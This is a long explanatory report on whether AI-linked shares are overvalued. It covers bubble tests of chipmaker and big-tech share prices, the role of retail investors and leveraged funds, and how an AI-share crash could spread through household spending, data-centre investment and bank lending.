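Nvidia's profits are central to the case that AI shares deserve their prices. In December, the company missed the deadline for its quarterly report. It told investors they could no longer rely on its earlier assurances about its financial controls, or on its auditor's (MarketWatch, *Nvidia's stock falls further as 10-Q filing is delayed*, 2026). It was also reviewing certain shipments of restricted products in Taiwan and any effect on its accounts. The shares fell 7.8% that day.

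Weak controls make errors more likely, but they don't prove that the profits are wrong. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, read the notice as showing that the weaknesses had caused no misstatement. That is some reassurance, but Nvidia's reviews weren't finished, so a misstatement could still emerge.

### Testing for explosive prices

Because F is hard to estimate, some statisticians ignore it and test the price alone for the acceleration that a growing bubble produces. Sarkar and Wells applied such a test to the Magnificent Seven and five other AI-exposed companies: Broadcom, Micron, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, and the software company Palantir.

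The test works like this:

1. Estimate how each day's price depends on the previous day's. In the equation price today = μ + δ × price yesterday + effects of recent changes + a random shock, the important number is δ.
2. Compare δ with 1. If δ is 1, the price wanders without any tendency to accelerate. If δ is below 1, the price tends to return to a normal level. If δ is above 1, the price is explosive, because each rise leads to a larger one.
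3. Begin with an early stretch of prices, then add one day at a time and estimate δ again. Multiply δ − 1 by the number of days to get the test statistic.
4. Compare the statistic with a cut-off that a price with δ = 1 would rarely exceed. Sarkar and Wells found theirs by simulating thousands of such prices.
5. Date the start of an episode from when the statistic rises above the cut-off and stays there for two months. Date the end from when it drops below a separate cut-off and stays there for a month.

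With 1,000 days of prices, the starting cut-off is about 0.69, so δ has to be above roughly 1.0007. Measured in dollars and compounded daily, a share price that rose smoothly by 19% a year would have a δ of that size.

The older test, which the economists Peter Phillips, Yangru Wu and Jun Yu published in 2011, assumes that the typical size of the random shocks never changes. But AI shares are more volatile in some months than in others, and in a volatile month a few big rises can look like the start of an explosion. Sarkar and Wells let the size of the shocks vary over time and choose cut-offs that still work when it does. They also use different cut-offs for the start and end of an explosion, because a price that has already exploded behaves differently from one that hasn't.

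| Company | Flagged by Sarkar and Wells, 2022–2026 | Flagged by the older test, 2022–2026 | Episode found by Sarkar and Wells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Yes | Yes | From October 2025, not over when the data ended |
| TSMC | Yes | Yes | From September 2025, not over when the data ended |
| Micron | Yes | Yes | From October 2025, not over when the data ended |
| Nvidia | Yes | Yes | November 2023 to September 2024 |
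| Broadcom, Palantir | Yes | Yes | Short |
| Meta, ASML | No | Yes | Short |
| Apple, Microsoft, Amazon | No | Yes | None |
| Tesla | No | No | June 2020 to March 2021 |

The older test flags 11 of the 12 companies, while Sarkar and Wells flag six. For 2018–2020, it flags ten of the 11 companies with enough data, while they flag only Tesla. They argue, fairly, that a test which finds bubbles nearly everywhere isn't very informative. But changing volatility may not explain the whole difference, because the older test's cut-off for 1,000 days is only about 0.02, which is much easier to exceed than 0.69.

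Sarkar and Wells also tested the Nasdaq index and found a bubble from April 1995 to September 2000 but none between 2020 and 2026. This fits the idea that any explosive prices are limited to certain companies. It isn't conclusive, because averaging across an index can hide explosive prices at individual companies if they occur at different times.

### What the test cannot show

The biggest problem is that profits can be explosive too. Micron has the strongest result of the twelve companies and is the only one whose range of plausible values for δ lies entirely above 1, but its quarterly profit also rose more than tenfold in a year. A share price that accelerates along with profits may be following F, with no contribution from B. Even Nvidia's episode, whose dates Sarkar and Wells treat as support for their method, begins with a surprisingly good earnings report.

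The end of an episode doesn't mean a crash either. According to the test, Nvidia's episode ended in September 2024, when its price stopped accelerating. But the shares reached $147 two months later, and by March 2026 the company was worth $4.49 trillion. Someone who sold when the test first detected the episode, or when the episode ended, would have missed large gains.

The test can also miss bubbles. In simulations with a known bubble, it found the start in 64% to 98% of cases, depending on when the bubble began and ended. The older test found it in 53% to 96%. The test wouldn't flag a share that has been far too expensive for years but whose price hasn't accelerated. Sarkar and Wells's method also allows for only one episode per share, so it can't show whether Nvidia has had a second.

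Some of the six flagged shares may also be false alarms. About 10% of ordinary prices would exceed the cut-off by chance, so a test of twelve ordinary shares should flag about one. Six is well above that, but AI shares often rise together, which makes several false alarms at once more likely than if they moved separately.

The test gives stronger evidence that some AI shares rose in an unusual way than that they were overpriced. Valuation ratios take account of profits, which the test does not, but they depend on forecasts. The case for a bubble in a particular company is strongest when its share price has accelerated and the shares also look expensive relative to profits that are likely to last.

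### Is the bubble only in some parts of the industry?

Wang and Chen recommend combining evidence in that way. They propose estimating the fundamental value of each AI-exposed company under several scenarios and testing whether the gap between price and estimated value is explosive. They would add measures of hype, share issuance and the likely return on data centres. Applying the test to that gap would deal with the Micron problem if the estimates of fundamental value were reasonably accurate.

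Wang and Chen argue that the industry should be judged layer by layer. The leading chipmakers and cloud companies have large revenues, high margins and products in short supply, which support their share prices. Wang and Chen see more signs of a bubble among highly valued private AI developers, application companies with thin profits, and speculative data-centre projects. Many application companies sell a thin layer of software on top of another company's model, and their customers can easily switch to a competitor. The paper's conclusion is "a real technological revolution with localized bubble dynamics".

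Wang and Chen's claim that bubbles are concentrated in the weaker layers is plausible, but they haven't shown it. Their paper contains no new results. It reviews other research and proposes a future study, and this claim is one of the hypotheses they want tested.

Sarkar and Wells's results seem to contradict Wang and Chen's, since most of the shares Sarkar and Wells flag belong to chipmakers, where Wang and Chen see the best support. The two papers can both be right if chipmakers' share prices exploded because their profits did. They also cover different companies. Wang and Chen worry most about private developers and data-centre projects, which Sarkar and Wells can't test because they have no daily share price.

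Even where profits support chipmakers' share prices, some of those profits come from spending by AI developers that may be overvalued. A bubble in one layer of the industry can therefore inflate fundamental value in another, or at least analysts' estimates of it. Comparing chipmakers with one another is a poor guide to whether their shares are overpriced, because they may all look fairly priced on profits that come from the same source.

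### How often sharp rises end in crashes

History offers a way to judge the danger without estimating F. In *Bubbles for Fama* (2019), Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You found 40 cases since the 1920s in which an American industry's shares had at least doubled in two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. In 21 of them, the industry's shares then fell by 40% or more within a two-year period.

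A crash after such a rise is therefore about as likely as not. With only 40 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 37% to 68%, and even that range is too narrow because industries often boom and crash together. The risk was higher when the rise came with high volatility and many new share issues. AI has had both, and the new issues include Anthropic's record share sale in November.

Whether AI counts as such a case depends on which companies are included. AI companies in the S&P 500 roughly tripled in value in the three years to February 2026. At an even pace, that is a gain of about 108% in two years, compared with 46% for the whole index, so the group beat the market by only about 62 percentage points. Chipmakers rose much more. Broadcom's share price went from about $47 to $325 in the three years to October 2025, according to Sarkar and Wells, a gain far above the threshold.

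Greenwood, Shleifer and You also found that average returns after these sharp rises were not unusually low, because the industries that kept rising made up for the ones that crashed. Wang and Chen stress this result. An investor who sold after every sharp rise would have avoided 21 crashes but missed the gains in most of the other 19 cases.

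## Whether private investors' speculation drives prices

Some people who think AI-linked shares cost too much blame retail investors, individuals who trade for themselves. On this view, retail investors buy because of exciting stories and past gains, and their buying holds prices above fundamental value. This would require them to buy more AI-linked shares than they sell, by enough to move prices, and professional investors to be unable or unwilling to push prices back down.

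### Why professionals may not correct the price

J. Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann explained in *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (1990) how mistaken investors can move share prices even when professionals know the prices are wrong. These "noise traders" misjudge what a share will sell for next year, by an amount that changes unpredictably. A professional who bets against overly optimistic noise traders can be right about the share and still lose money, because the noise traders may be even more optimistic when the professional has to close the bet.

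For a share with a fundamental value of $100, the price in their model is:

price = 100 + m(b − a) / (1 + r) + ma / r − c

Here m is the fraction of investors who are noise traders, b is their current overestimate of next year's price in dollars, a is their average overestimate, and r is the interest rate. The last term, c, is a discount investors demand because the noise traders' mood is risky.

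Suppose noise traders are 20% of investors and the interest rate is 5%. If they overestimate by $1 on average, that adds $4 to the price, because everyone expects the optimism to last. If they currently overestimate by $11, the extra $10 adds only another $1.90, because the extra optimism will probably fade. The discount c then lowers the price, and it grows as noise traders become more erratic, so in this model only their optimism can make shares expensive.

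The usual way to bet against an expensive share is to borrow it, sell it and hope to buy it back for less. If a share worth $80 trades at $100, someone who does this expects to gain $20. If the price first rises to $150, they are $50 down and have to put up more cash as security. Shleifer and Robert Vishny added in *The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997) that most professionals manage other people's money. Clients tend to withdraw it after losses, which can force the manager to end the bet when the share is most overpriced.

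Short sellers also have to pay to borrow shares. Sharegain's *Retail is a structural force* (2026) put worldwide revenue from lending securities at a record $8.8 billion in the first half of 2026, a third more than a year earlier. That total depends on the amount of lending as well as the fees, and shares in companies as large as Nvidia are usually cheap to borrow. The risk of betting against the biggest AI companies too early is probably a greater obstacle than the fee.

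Some professional investors don't try to correct inflated prices. Markus Brunnermeier and Stefan Nagel found in *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble* (2004) that hedge funds owned a lot of technology shares during the dotcom boom and reduced many of those holdings before prices fell. Their buying had helped to raise prices that, in textbook theory, professional investors would have pushed down.

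### What a dollar of buying adds to prices

*In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* (2021), by Xavier Gabaix and Ralph Koijen, estimates that each dollar investors move into the US stock market raises its total value by about $5. They call this the inelastic markets hypothesis. Many large investors follow rules about how much to hold in shares, so few of them sell when prices rise.

Suppose one fund owns all the shares in a small market, worth $80, and has $20 in cash. It must keep 80% of its assets in shares. A private investor then buys $1 of shares from it. The fund now has $21 in cash, so its remaining shares have to be worth $84 to make up 80% of its assets. Including the private investor's shares, the whole market is worth about $85, or about $5 more than before, although nobody has learned anything new about the companies.

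The multiplier in this example is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8), or 5. It would be smaller if the fund were willing to hold fewer shares when they became expensive.

EconoTimes' *Retail Investors Net Bought $1.86 Billion in Nvidia Over Five Sessions* (2026) reported that Nvidia accounted for 34.1% of retail investors' net buying across the market in the five trading days to 12 November. Their total net buying was therefore about $5.5 billion. If each dollar of net buying raised the market's value by $5, this would have added about $27 billion, less than 0.05% of a market worth roughly $60 trillion.

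If retail investors bought at that pace for 50 weeks and the effect never faded, their buying would raise the market by a little over 2%. That would matter in a year like 2026, when the S&P 500 had gained about 7% by early November, but it is tiny compared with the index's 76% gain in the three years to February 2026. With a multiplier of 5, it would take inflows of about 15% of the market's starting value to explain that gain.

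The multiplier may also be too high. Money often enters the market because of good news, which would have raised prices anyway. Gabaix and Koijen try to avoid this problem by isolating unusual trades by particular groups of investors, but those groups may have been reacting to news that the data don't capture. The effect should also weaken over time, as patient investors sell expensive shares and companies issue new ones.

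Buying Nvidia shares often brings no new money into the stock market, because a private investor may sell an index fund to pay for them. Estimates of the effect on a single company's value are much lower than those for the whole market, nearer $1 per dollar spent, because investors swap one company's shares for another's more readily than they swap shares for bonds. Across the range of estimates, the $1.86 billion spent on Nvidia would have added between about $2 billion and $9 billion to its value. Randewich and Mikolajczak (2026) reported in *Retail buyers limit Nvidia stock rout* that Nvidia lost about $550 billion in the same week.

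### Trading a lot is different from setting the price

Retail investors traded $5.4 trillion in 2025, according to figures from Vanda Research, which tracks their orders, reported by Fortune (2026). Their share of all trading is much less clear. The crypto news site BeInCrypto cited an estimate from the market newsletter The Kobeissi Letter that they made up about 20% of US share volume in the third quarter of 2025, just below the record set in early 2021. But BeInCrypto later cited the same newsletter as putting the 2021 peak at 11.5%. *Leveraged ETFs have stopped being a niche trade*, from the data firm Ultumus, puts the share of "active" retail traders at about 5.5%.

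These figures can't all measure the same thing, because the lowest leaves out private investors who seldom trade, and the others may differ in which orders they count as retail. A rise from 5.5% in one source to 20% in another would therefore not be evidence of a real increase.

Even a perfect measure of trading volume wouldn't show who sets prices. If two private investors sell the same $10,000 of shares back and forth ten times, they create $100,000 of volume but no net demand. Prices can also move with very little trading. After bad news, buyers lower their offers, and the next trade happens at a much lower price.

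Net purchases are a better guide, and they are far smaller. The $5.4 trillion works out at about $108 billion every five trading days. Retail investors' net buying of $5.5 billion in November 2026 was about a twentieth of that. But net purchases don't show whether eager buyers pushed the price up or eager sellers pushed it down, because retail investors' net purchases always equal everyone else's net sales.

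The best evidence for the claim about private investors comes from late 2025. *Volatility challenges risk-taking* (2025), from the Bank for International Settlements, an organization owned by central banks, found that private investors were putting money into US share funds while institutions were taking it out. Giulio Cornelli, Marco Lombardi and Andreas Schrimpf wrote in the same publication that the private investors' money had softened the effect of the institutions' withdrawals. Private investors were therefore helping to support prices.

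The evidence that professionals couldn't correct prices is mainly about gold. Funds that hold gold traded for more than their gold was worth, a gap that should be easy to correct by creating new fund shares and selling them. A lasting premium suggests that buying was strong and that something hindered that trade. AI shares have no comparable underlying asset to check their prices against, and the BIS's fund figures cover US shares in general rather than AI-linked ones.

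The timing in 2026 fits less well with the claim that retail investors' speculation drives prices. Between 12 and 27 February, the trading platform eToro polled 11,000 retail investors in 13 countries. Finance Magnates' *Retail Investors Turn Cooler on AI Stocks* reported that 43% expected AI shares to rise in 2026, down from 52% a quarter earlier. By March, retail investors' share of trading had dropped to about the level of the 2022 bear market, according to BeInCrypto. AI shares then surged between March and May.

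Retail trading volume became unusually high in May and June, when it was 65% above its 2025 level, according to figures from the trading firm Citadel Securities in Sharegain's report. The timing suggests that many private investors joined a rise that had started without them, though they may have prolonged it.

### Options, leveraged funds and borrowed money

Retail investors can have a larger effect than their cash purchases suggest if they use options, leveraged funds or loans.

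A call option gives its buyer the right to buy a share at a fixed price until a certain date. The dealer who sells it usually buys some of the shares as protection. If an option on 100 shares gains 50 cents per share for every $1 rise in the share price, the dealer holds 50 shares as protection. If the price rises and the option starts to gain 70 cents per share for each further dollar, the dealer buys another 20 shares, which can push the price up further. If the price falls, the dealer has to sell shares.

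Options accounted for about $650 billion of retail investors' trading in 2025, or about 12% by Vanda's figures. Citadel found that daily options volume in 2026 was running more than 15% above the previous year's, Finance Magnates reported. Retail customers had been net buyers of options in 41 of 42 weeks. Citadel's Scott Rubner read this as a steady appetite for risk, though private investors also buy puts, which gain value when a share falls.

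In March 2026, BeInCrypto reported that options expiring on the day they are traded made up 57% of options volume, the lowest share since early 2025. A share that high is typical of options on the S&P 500, not of options on individual AI companies. Dealers also unwind their hedges when an option expires, so same-day options can make prices swing more during an afternoon without keeping them high for a year.

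Leveraged exchange-traded funds are a better candidate for moving AI shares, because some of them follow a single company. A fund that doubles a share's daily return has to adjust its position every day:

1. The fund starts with $100 of investors' money and $200 of exposure to the share.
2. The share rises 10%. The fund's exposure grows to $220 and its investors' money to $120.
3. To stay at double, it needs $240 of exposure, so it buys another $20.
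4. If the share had fallen 10%, the fund would have had $180 of exposure and $80 of investors' money. It would have needed only $160 of exposure and sold $20.

A fund with assets A that multiplies daily returns by L must trade A × L × (L − 1) × R after a return of R. A fund with $100 in assets that triples daily returns must therefore buy $60 after a 10% rise. Funds that bet against a share also buy when it rises and sell when it falls.

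Ultumus counted 452 leveraged funds with $160.5 billion in November 2025, and attributed about 90% of their turnover to active retail traders. If all that money were in funds that double share returns, a 5% fall in a day would force them to sell about $16 billion, three times retail investors' net purchases in the five days to 12 November 2026. The true figure would differ because some funds track commodities, currencies or cryptocurrencies and others use different multiples. Still, retail investors can add to a sell-off through their funds even while buying shares directly.

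Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board, an international group of financial authorities, warned the G20 countries in August 2026 that leveraged funds could amplify a fall in the market. Glow (2026), in *Friday Facts*, replied that these funds had received only 0.85% of the money flowing into exchange-traded funds. That figure is good evidence against the idea that leveraged funds hold up the whole market, but weaker evidence against Bailey's worry, because how much the funds are forced to trade depends on how much they own and how far prices move.

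The investment newsletter Market Matters reported that more than 30% of the share funds launched in 2026 were leveraged. It also found that lending to South Korean investors for share purchases had doubled in a year, driven by leveraged funds tied to Samsung and SK Hynix. This is the clearest link between retail borrowing and particular AI-linked companies, though it concerns the South Korean stock market rather than the US one.

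In the United States, Continuum Economics noted that margin debt, the money investors borrow from brokers against their shares, had risen sharply along with share prices. Some of that rise is automatic, since more valuable shares let their owners borrow more. An investor who buys shares with $50 of their own money and $50 of borrowed money has $20 left after the debt if the shares fall 30%. The broker may then demand cash or sell the shares, and selling them makes the fall worse.

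American households also have more of their wealth in shares than they did during the dotcom boom, according to Finance News Network's *BIS Warns on Global Financial Stability Risks*. This is weak evidence that they have been buying, because rising share prices also increase the proportion. If a household has $40,000 in shares and $60,000 in other assets, a 50% rise in the shares takes them from 40% to 50% of its wealth without any purchases. The figure is more useful for judging how much households could lose.

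### Index funds, hedge funds and companies

Funds Society's *My stock has become a meme* argues that people who blame retail investors for market swings treat one cause as the only one. It points to Citadel's own list of forces, which also includes concentration, passive investing and leverage.

Passive investing mostly means index funds, and much of the money in them is retirement saving. Almost half of the money in an S&P 500 fund goes into AI-linked companies, whatever the saver thinks of AI. The fund buys the same fraction of every company, so it doesn't favour AI companies over the rest of the index. It can still raise their relative prices if the money comes from managers who held a smaller proportion of AI shares than the index. Steady pension contributions fit Gabaix and Koijen's theory better than a burst of Nvidia purchases, because they bring new money into shares every month.

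Foreign savers do much the same when they buy a world index fund, which holds mostly American shares. But in late 2025, according to BIS's *Markets recalibrate amid shifting currents* (2026), investors moved away from large American companies and growth shares, and funds for Europe and other regions attracted more money than US funds.

Companies also buy their own shares, and Continuum Economics lists these buybacks among the supports for the US market. The big AI spenders now have much less cash to spare for them. Issuing new shares has the opposite effect to buybacks. Anthropic's record share sale in November raised about 15 times as much as retail investors' net purchases in the five days to 12 November.

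Hedge funds may be the most important group for short-term price swings because they borrow so much. The Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) described rising hedge fund leverage across several strategies, including shares. A year later, the Fed found that leverage was the highest since its data began in 2013 and that a small number of funds accounted for most of it, according to the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经. Much of this borrowing supports trades in government bonds, so it doesn't measure bets on AI. But a fund that loses money on bonds may have to sell shares to repay its lenders.

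Optimism also extends beyond private investors. BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026) calls sentiment a major driver of share valuations. It found that investors were accepting less reward for risk on the 30 largest US shares than before the pandemic, and that the exuberance spanned industries and countries. Professionals own a large part of those shares, and an optimistic pension manager can overpay just as a private investor can, with far more money.

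### Who bought and who sold in autumn 2026

Nvidia lost almost a third of its value in the five weeks after the Nasdaq's October high. Private investors and professionals both sold during the worst of the fall. On 5 November, when the Nasdaq entered a correction, private investors sold more than they bought for most of the day. They then bought over $100 million of shares in the last ten minutes, which sharply reduced their net sales, according to International Business Times' *Retail Investors Dumped Stocks As Wall Street Crashed* (2026).

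On the same day, the net leverage of US long-short hedge funds fell 5%, the fifth-largest one-day drop since 2010. These funds own some shares and bet against others, and net leverage is the value of the shares they own minus the value of their bets against shares, relative to their investors' money. The funds can reduce it by selling shares or by increasing their bets against them, and both put downward pressure on prices.

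Retail investors then went back to Nvidia. Hedgeweek's *Retail investors pour $1.6bn into Nvidia despite AI selloff* reported that they bought about $1.6 billion of its shares over three days in November. Their purchases over the five days to 12 November totalled $1.86 billion, more than in 99% of earlier five-day periods for Nvidia, yet the shares fell 8.6% over those days. Other investors must have been net sellers.

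On 12 November, after Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive, Nvidia's shares fell as much as 14% at the open. Vanda estimated that retail investors bought $111 million of the shares in the first half hour, a record. By noon, customers of the broker Fidelity had placed 394,818 orders to buy Nvidia and 80,088 to sell. Advanced Micro Devices, another chipmaker, and Nebius, an AI cloud company, had the next most orders, so interest was concentrated in AI-linked shares. By the afternoon, Nvidia's loss for the day had narrowed to 5%.

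Professionals who decided that the opening price was too low must have driven most of the rebound, although its timing seems to point to retail investors. For a company worth roughly $4 trillion, a recovery of nine percentage points adds more than $350 billion in market value. Even if each dollar of purchases raised that value by $5, the recovery would have taken over $70 billion of purchases, almost 40 times what retail investors spent on Nvidia in all five days.

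Retail investors were buying a share that had been falling for weeks, so these purchases don't look much like a chase after past gains. Mark Hackett, chief market strategist at Nationwide Financial, said of buying after falls that "every time it works, it gets further reinforced." Vanda likewise described investors as "conditioned to buy weakness". Finance Magnates suggested this habit might put an informal floor under prices, but Nvidia's shares still fell by almost a third.

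The buyers also were not clearly paying more than professionals thought the shares were worth. Analysts at the investment firm Baird cut their price target for Nvidia by 60% that week, but their new target of $200 was still well above the market price of $164. Even on Reddit's trading forum wallstreetbets, 60% of comments about Nvidia were negative.

The autumn figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that retail investors had been holding up AI shares. If they had, prices should have fallen because these investors stopped buying. They did sell on 5 November, but Nvidia also fell on days when they were buying it in near-record amounts. Changes in professional investors' expectations of AI profits explain the falls better. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) similarly links the market's volatility to repeated swings in expectations about AI companies' earnings, and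 says that weaknesses such as high leverage amplified some moves.

Retail investors are best described as amplifiers of price moves. They supported US shares in late 2025 while institutions withdrew, and they traded heavily after AI shares had already surged in spring 2026. Their leveraged funds magnify both rises and falls. Their direct purchases probably reduced Nvidia's fall slightly in November, but were too small to stop it and much too small to explain why AI-linked shares roughly tripled in the three years to February 2026.

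## How losses in AI shares would spread

A fall in Nvidia's shares would affect a supermarket only if people or companies reacted to it. Shareholders might spend less in the supermarket's shops, or a cloud company might cancel a data centre and leave builders who are customers of the supermarket without work. A bank that had lost money on AI loans might refuse the supermarket credit, and a fund that had lost money on AI shares might sell its supermarket shares to raise cash.

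### Households spend less

People tend to spend a little more when their shares rise and a little less when their shares fall, which economists call the wealth effect. If American households lost $10 trillion and cut their yearly spending by three cents for each dollar lost, they would spend $300 billion less a year, or about 0.9% of US annual output of roughly $34 trillion.

Published estimates of the three cents differ. *Too many thoughts on AI driven spending*, a presentation by Josh Bivens for the left-leaning Economic Policy Institute, uses two cents. *Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy* (2021), by Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, Plamen Nenov and Alp Simsek, estimates 3.2 cents by comparing jobs and pay in American counties whose residents owned different amounts of shares. A forecast by Gita Gopinath, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), implies about 3.4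 cents. According to the podcast The Indicator from Planet Money (2025), she expects a $20 trillion loss to take 3.5 points off US consumption growth. Consumption makes up about two thirds of US output.

| Spending cut per dollar lost | Households lose $6 trillion | Households lose $10 trillion | Households lose $20 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cents | 0.4% of US output | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 3 cents | 0.5% | 0.9% | 1.8% |
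| 3.4 cents | 0.6% | 1.0% | 2.0% |

The size of the loss matters more than the choice between two cents and three. In Bivens's example, households lose $10 trillion when share prices fall by a quarter, so they must own about $40 trillion of shares. If their holdings resemble the S&P 500, a 30% fall in AI-linked shares alone would cost them about $6 trillion. AI-linked shares would have to halve for households to lose $10 trillion with no fall in other shares.

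The drop in spending would hurt growth mainly once. If households cut their spending by $300 billion and keep it at the lower level, output falls in the first year but doesn't fall by another $300 billion in the second. The cut might also take more than a year to arrive, as Bivens notes, and a quick recovery in share prices would prevent most of it. But the table leaves out the further cuts in spending by waiters and shop workers who lose income.

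A crash would hurt companies that were sound beforehand by reducing consumer spending. Wealthier people own most of the shares, so the losses would fall mainly on the customers who were still spending in May while poorer ones cut back. Exporters in other countries would also suffer, because American consumers' spending equals almost a fifth of the world's output, according to S&P Global (2025).

### AI building slows

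If investors lost faith in AI, cloud companies would find it harder to raise money and would have less reason to build data centres. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh estimates in *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026) that American data centres and their power supply will take about $10.3 trillion of investment from 2025 to 2032. That averages 3.6% of the country's output a year, a larger share than it spent on railways, electrification or telecoms at the height of those booms.

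However, much of the money goes abroad. In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines* (2026), the Harvard economist Jason Furman assumes that 75% of the extra data-centre spending goes on imports. The proportion is close to 90% for computers but only about 10% for construction. If a cloud company spends $100 million on servers and $90 million of that goes to foreign factories, US investment rises by $100 million and imports by $90 million, so US output rises by only $10 million. If the company cancels the order, the United States loses that $10 million of output and the foreign factories lose the other $90 million.

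Furman used the Federal Reserve staff's forecasting model to estimate what would happen if the data-centre boom ended and AI shares lost their gains. US growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the next year and a quarter of a point lower in the year after, "nothing resembling a recession". But the model treats a bust as roughly a boom in reverse, only faster. Defaults and forced sales happen mostly during a bust, so his estimate is probably closer to a mild case than to a worst case.

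The countries that make the hardware are more exposed. Lawder's *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026) names South Korea, Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand among the main beneficiaries of AI demand. South Korea's exports in September were more than 80% higher than a year earlier, according to 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026), a Chinese report on the IMF's autumn forecasts.

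In the United States, construction companies would have the hardest time replacing lost data-centre work. Over the past year, after adjusting for costs, spending on non-residential building other than data centres and power fell 13%, and factory building fell 22%. Electricians who left data-centre sites would find fewer other sites hiring.

Existing contracts would slow the fall. A project with signed loans can still go ahead after its owner's shares fall, but the owner may not start another. Torsten Sløk pointed out in February that lenders had already committed money for many of the data centres planned for 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported. That protection is running out as the year ends, though some cloud companies have orders until 2028.

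### Why 92% and 0.3% can both be right

Furman also produced the best-known figure for AI's importance to the economy. He calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US growth in the first half of 2025, although it was only 4% of output (Fortune, 2025). Without it, output would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1% (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*). Yet in November 2026 he estimated that the data-centre boom had raised output by only about 0.3%.

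The 92% is a share of six months' *growth*, while the 0.3% compares total US output with what it would have been without the boom. Growth was slow in early 2025, so even modest spending could equal most of it.

Imports explain most of the remaining difference. Suppose an economy of $1,000 grows by $10 while spending on computers rises by $9.20. If $6.90 of that increase goes to imports, the computers add only $2.30 to the country's output, or 23% of the growth, rather than the 92% implied by the total increase in spending. Without the computers, the economy would still have grown by $7.70.

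Furman's newer estimate subtracts imports. Data-centre spending in the third quarter of 2026 exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of output, and imported equipment made up about one percentage point of that. The other effects in the model, such as higher interest rates and extra spending by people who earned money from the boom, roughly cancel out.

The 92% includes all business software and computers, whether or not they were related to AI, while the 0.3% includes only spending above the 2015 to 2022 trend on data-centre construction, computers and communications equipment. Furman had also warned in 2025 that interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower without AI, so other industries might have made up about half of the lost growth.

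Other large figures also leave unclear how much of the spending went to imports. The World Economic Forum's *How data centres and AI are becoming a new engine of growth* (2025) attributed 80% of the increase in US private domestic demand in early 2025 to data centres and related technology, but domestic demand includes spending on imports. The Economic Policy Institute's *How AI spending is impacting the U.S. economy* estimated that AI building and rising share prices together added more than a percentage point to growth, but called the import share an open question.

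The 0.3% figure is the better measure of what Americans would lose in a bust. Adding the spending that came from higher share prices brings it to about 0.6%. The boom adds to growth only while it is getting bigger. Furman calculates that if data-centre spending levelled off at 1.6% of output, US output would settle about 0.45% higher than without the boom, and the boost to yearly growth would fade to nothing even without a crash.

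### Does AI hide a weak economy?

The 0.6% boost built up over a little more than two years, so it added less than 0.3 percentage points a year to growth on average. The IMF expects the US economy to grow 2.3% in 2026, according to *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (Kurtenbach, 2026). Without AI, growth would have been closer to 2%, so AI is not hiding a recession.

That makes some earlier descriptions look too strong. In *AI Can Lift Global Growth*, Estevao (2026) wrote that output "would have been markedly weaker" without AI. Gizmodo reported that Furman himself had said the US economy was "firing on one cylinder".

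Still, parts of the economy are weak. Private investment excluding data centres and their equipment fell from 16.8% of output in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Furman's model suggests that AI has helped cause some of this weakness. The boom added demand to an economy that already had nearly full employment and too much inflation. In those conditions the Federal Reserve sets interest rates higher than it otherwise would, which hurts housing in particular. Homebuilders struggling with high mortgage rates might therefore do slightly better if AI investment slowed.

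AI could eventually help the economy by letting companies produce more with the same workers. But *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), found that AI's effect on productivity was still small. For now, AI mostly adds to spending, so it competes with other industries for money, electricity and memory chips.

The claim that AI is hiding a weak economy fits parts of Asia better. Asian factories make much of the AI equipment, so spending on it adds to their countries' output instead of being subtracted as imports. 凤凰网 reported that surging exports there were masking weak consumer spending.

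### Lenders take losses

Losses on shares make shareholders poorer, but losses on loans may also lead lenders to stop lending to other borrowers. This could start if an AI developer or data-centre operator stopped making its payments.

Losses at one AI company could spread to others because large deals link them closely. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) reviews 14 circular deals made since 2023, in which AI companies received about $300 billion in equity investment and $650 billion in debt in exchange for promises of $1.4 trillion in future revenue. Stan (2026) reports in *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction* that Jason Wu, an IMF official, warned of a "triple whammy" from such deals. If a developer got into trouble, its suppliers would expect less revenue from it, their shares in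 it would lose value, and the debt behind the deals would lose value too.

Suppose borrowers defaulted on a third of the $650 billion and lenders recovered 40% of that part. The lenders would lose $130 billion, which is tiny beside a $10 trillion fall in household wealth. But a loss can do more damage at a bank, because a bank lends mostly other people's money:

1. A bank has $100 of loans. Depositors supplied $90 of the money and shareholders supplied $10.
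2. It loses $3 on a data-centre loan. It now has $97 of loans and $7 of shareholders' money.
3. To get shareholders' money back to 10% of its loans, it has to shrink its lending to $70.

The bank has cut $27 of lending because of a $3 loss. If banks bore the whole $130 billion and all reacted this way, they would cut lending by almost $1.2 trillion, and the companies that lost loans could have no link to AI.

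The real effect would be much smaller, because banks usually hold more capital than they need and can raise more. Many of the lenders are also non-banks, such as bond investors and private credit funds, which lend directly to companies and often can't face a sudden run by depositors. Kristalina Georgieva (2026), in *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong*, argues that existing limits on banks' total lending and on their lending to any one borrower can contain the risk. The big cloud companies could also cover many losses themselves.

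Outsiders can't easily see who would bear the losses. In *What happens if the AI bubble bursts?*, the consultancy Oliver Wyman expects private credit funds to supply more than $1 trillion of AI debt, and describes a $27.2 billion financing for a Meta data centre that drew on several debt markets at once. Banks discovered in 2008 that they were far more exposed to American housing than their own reports had shown. A bank could similarly underestimate its exposure to a data centre if it lends to the operator, the landlord and a fund that lends to both.

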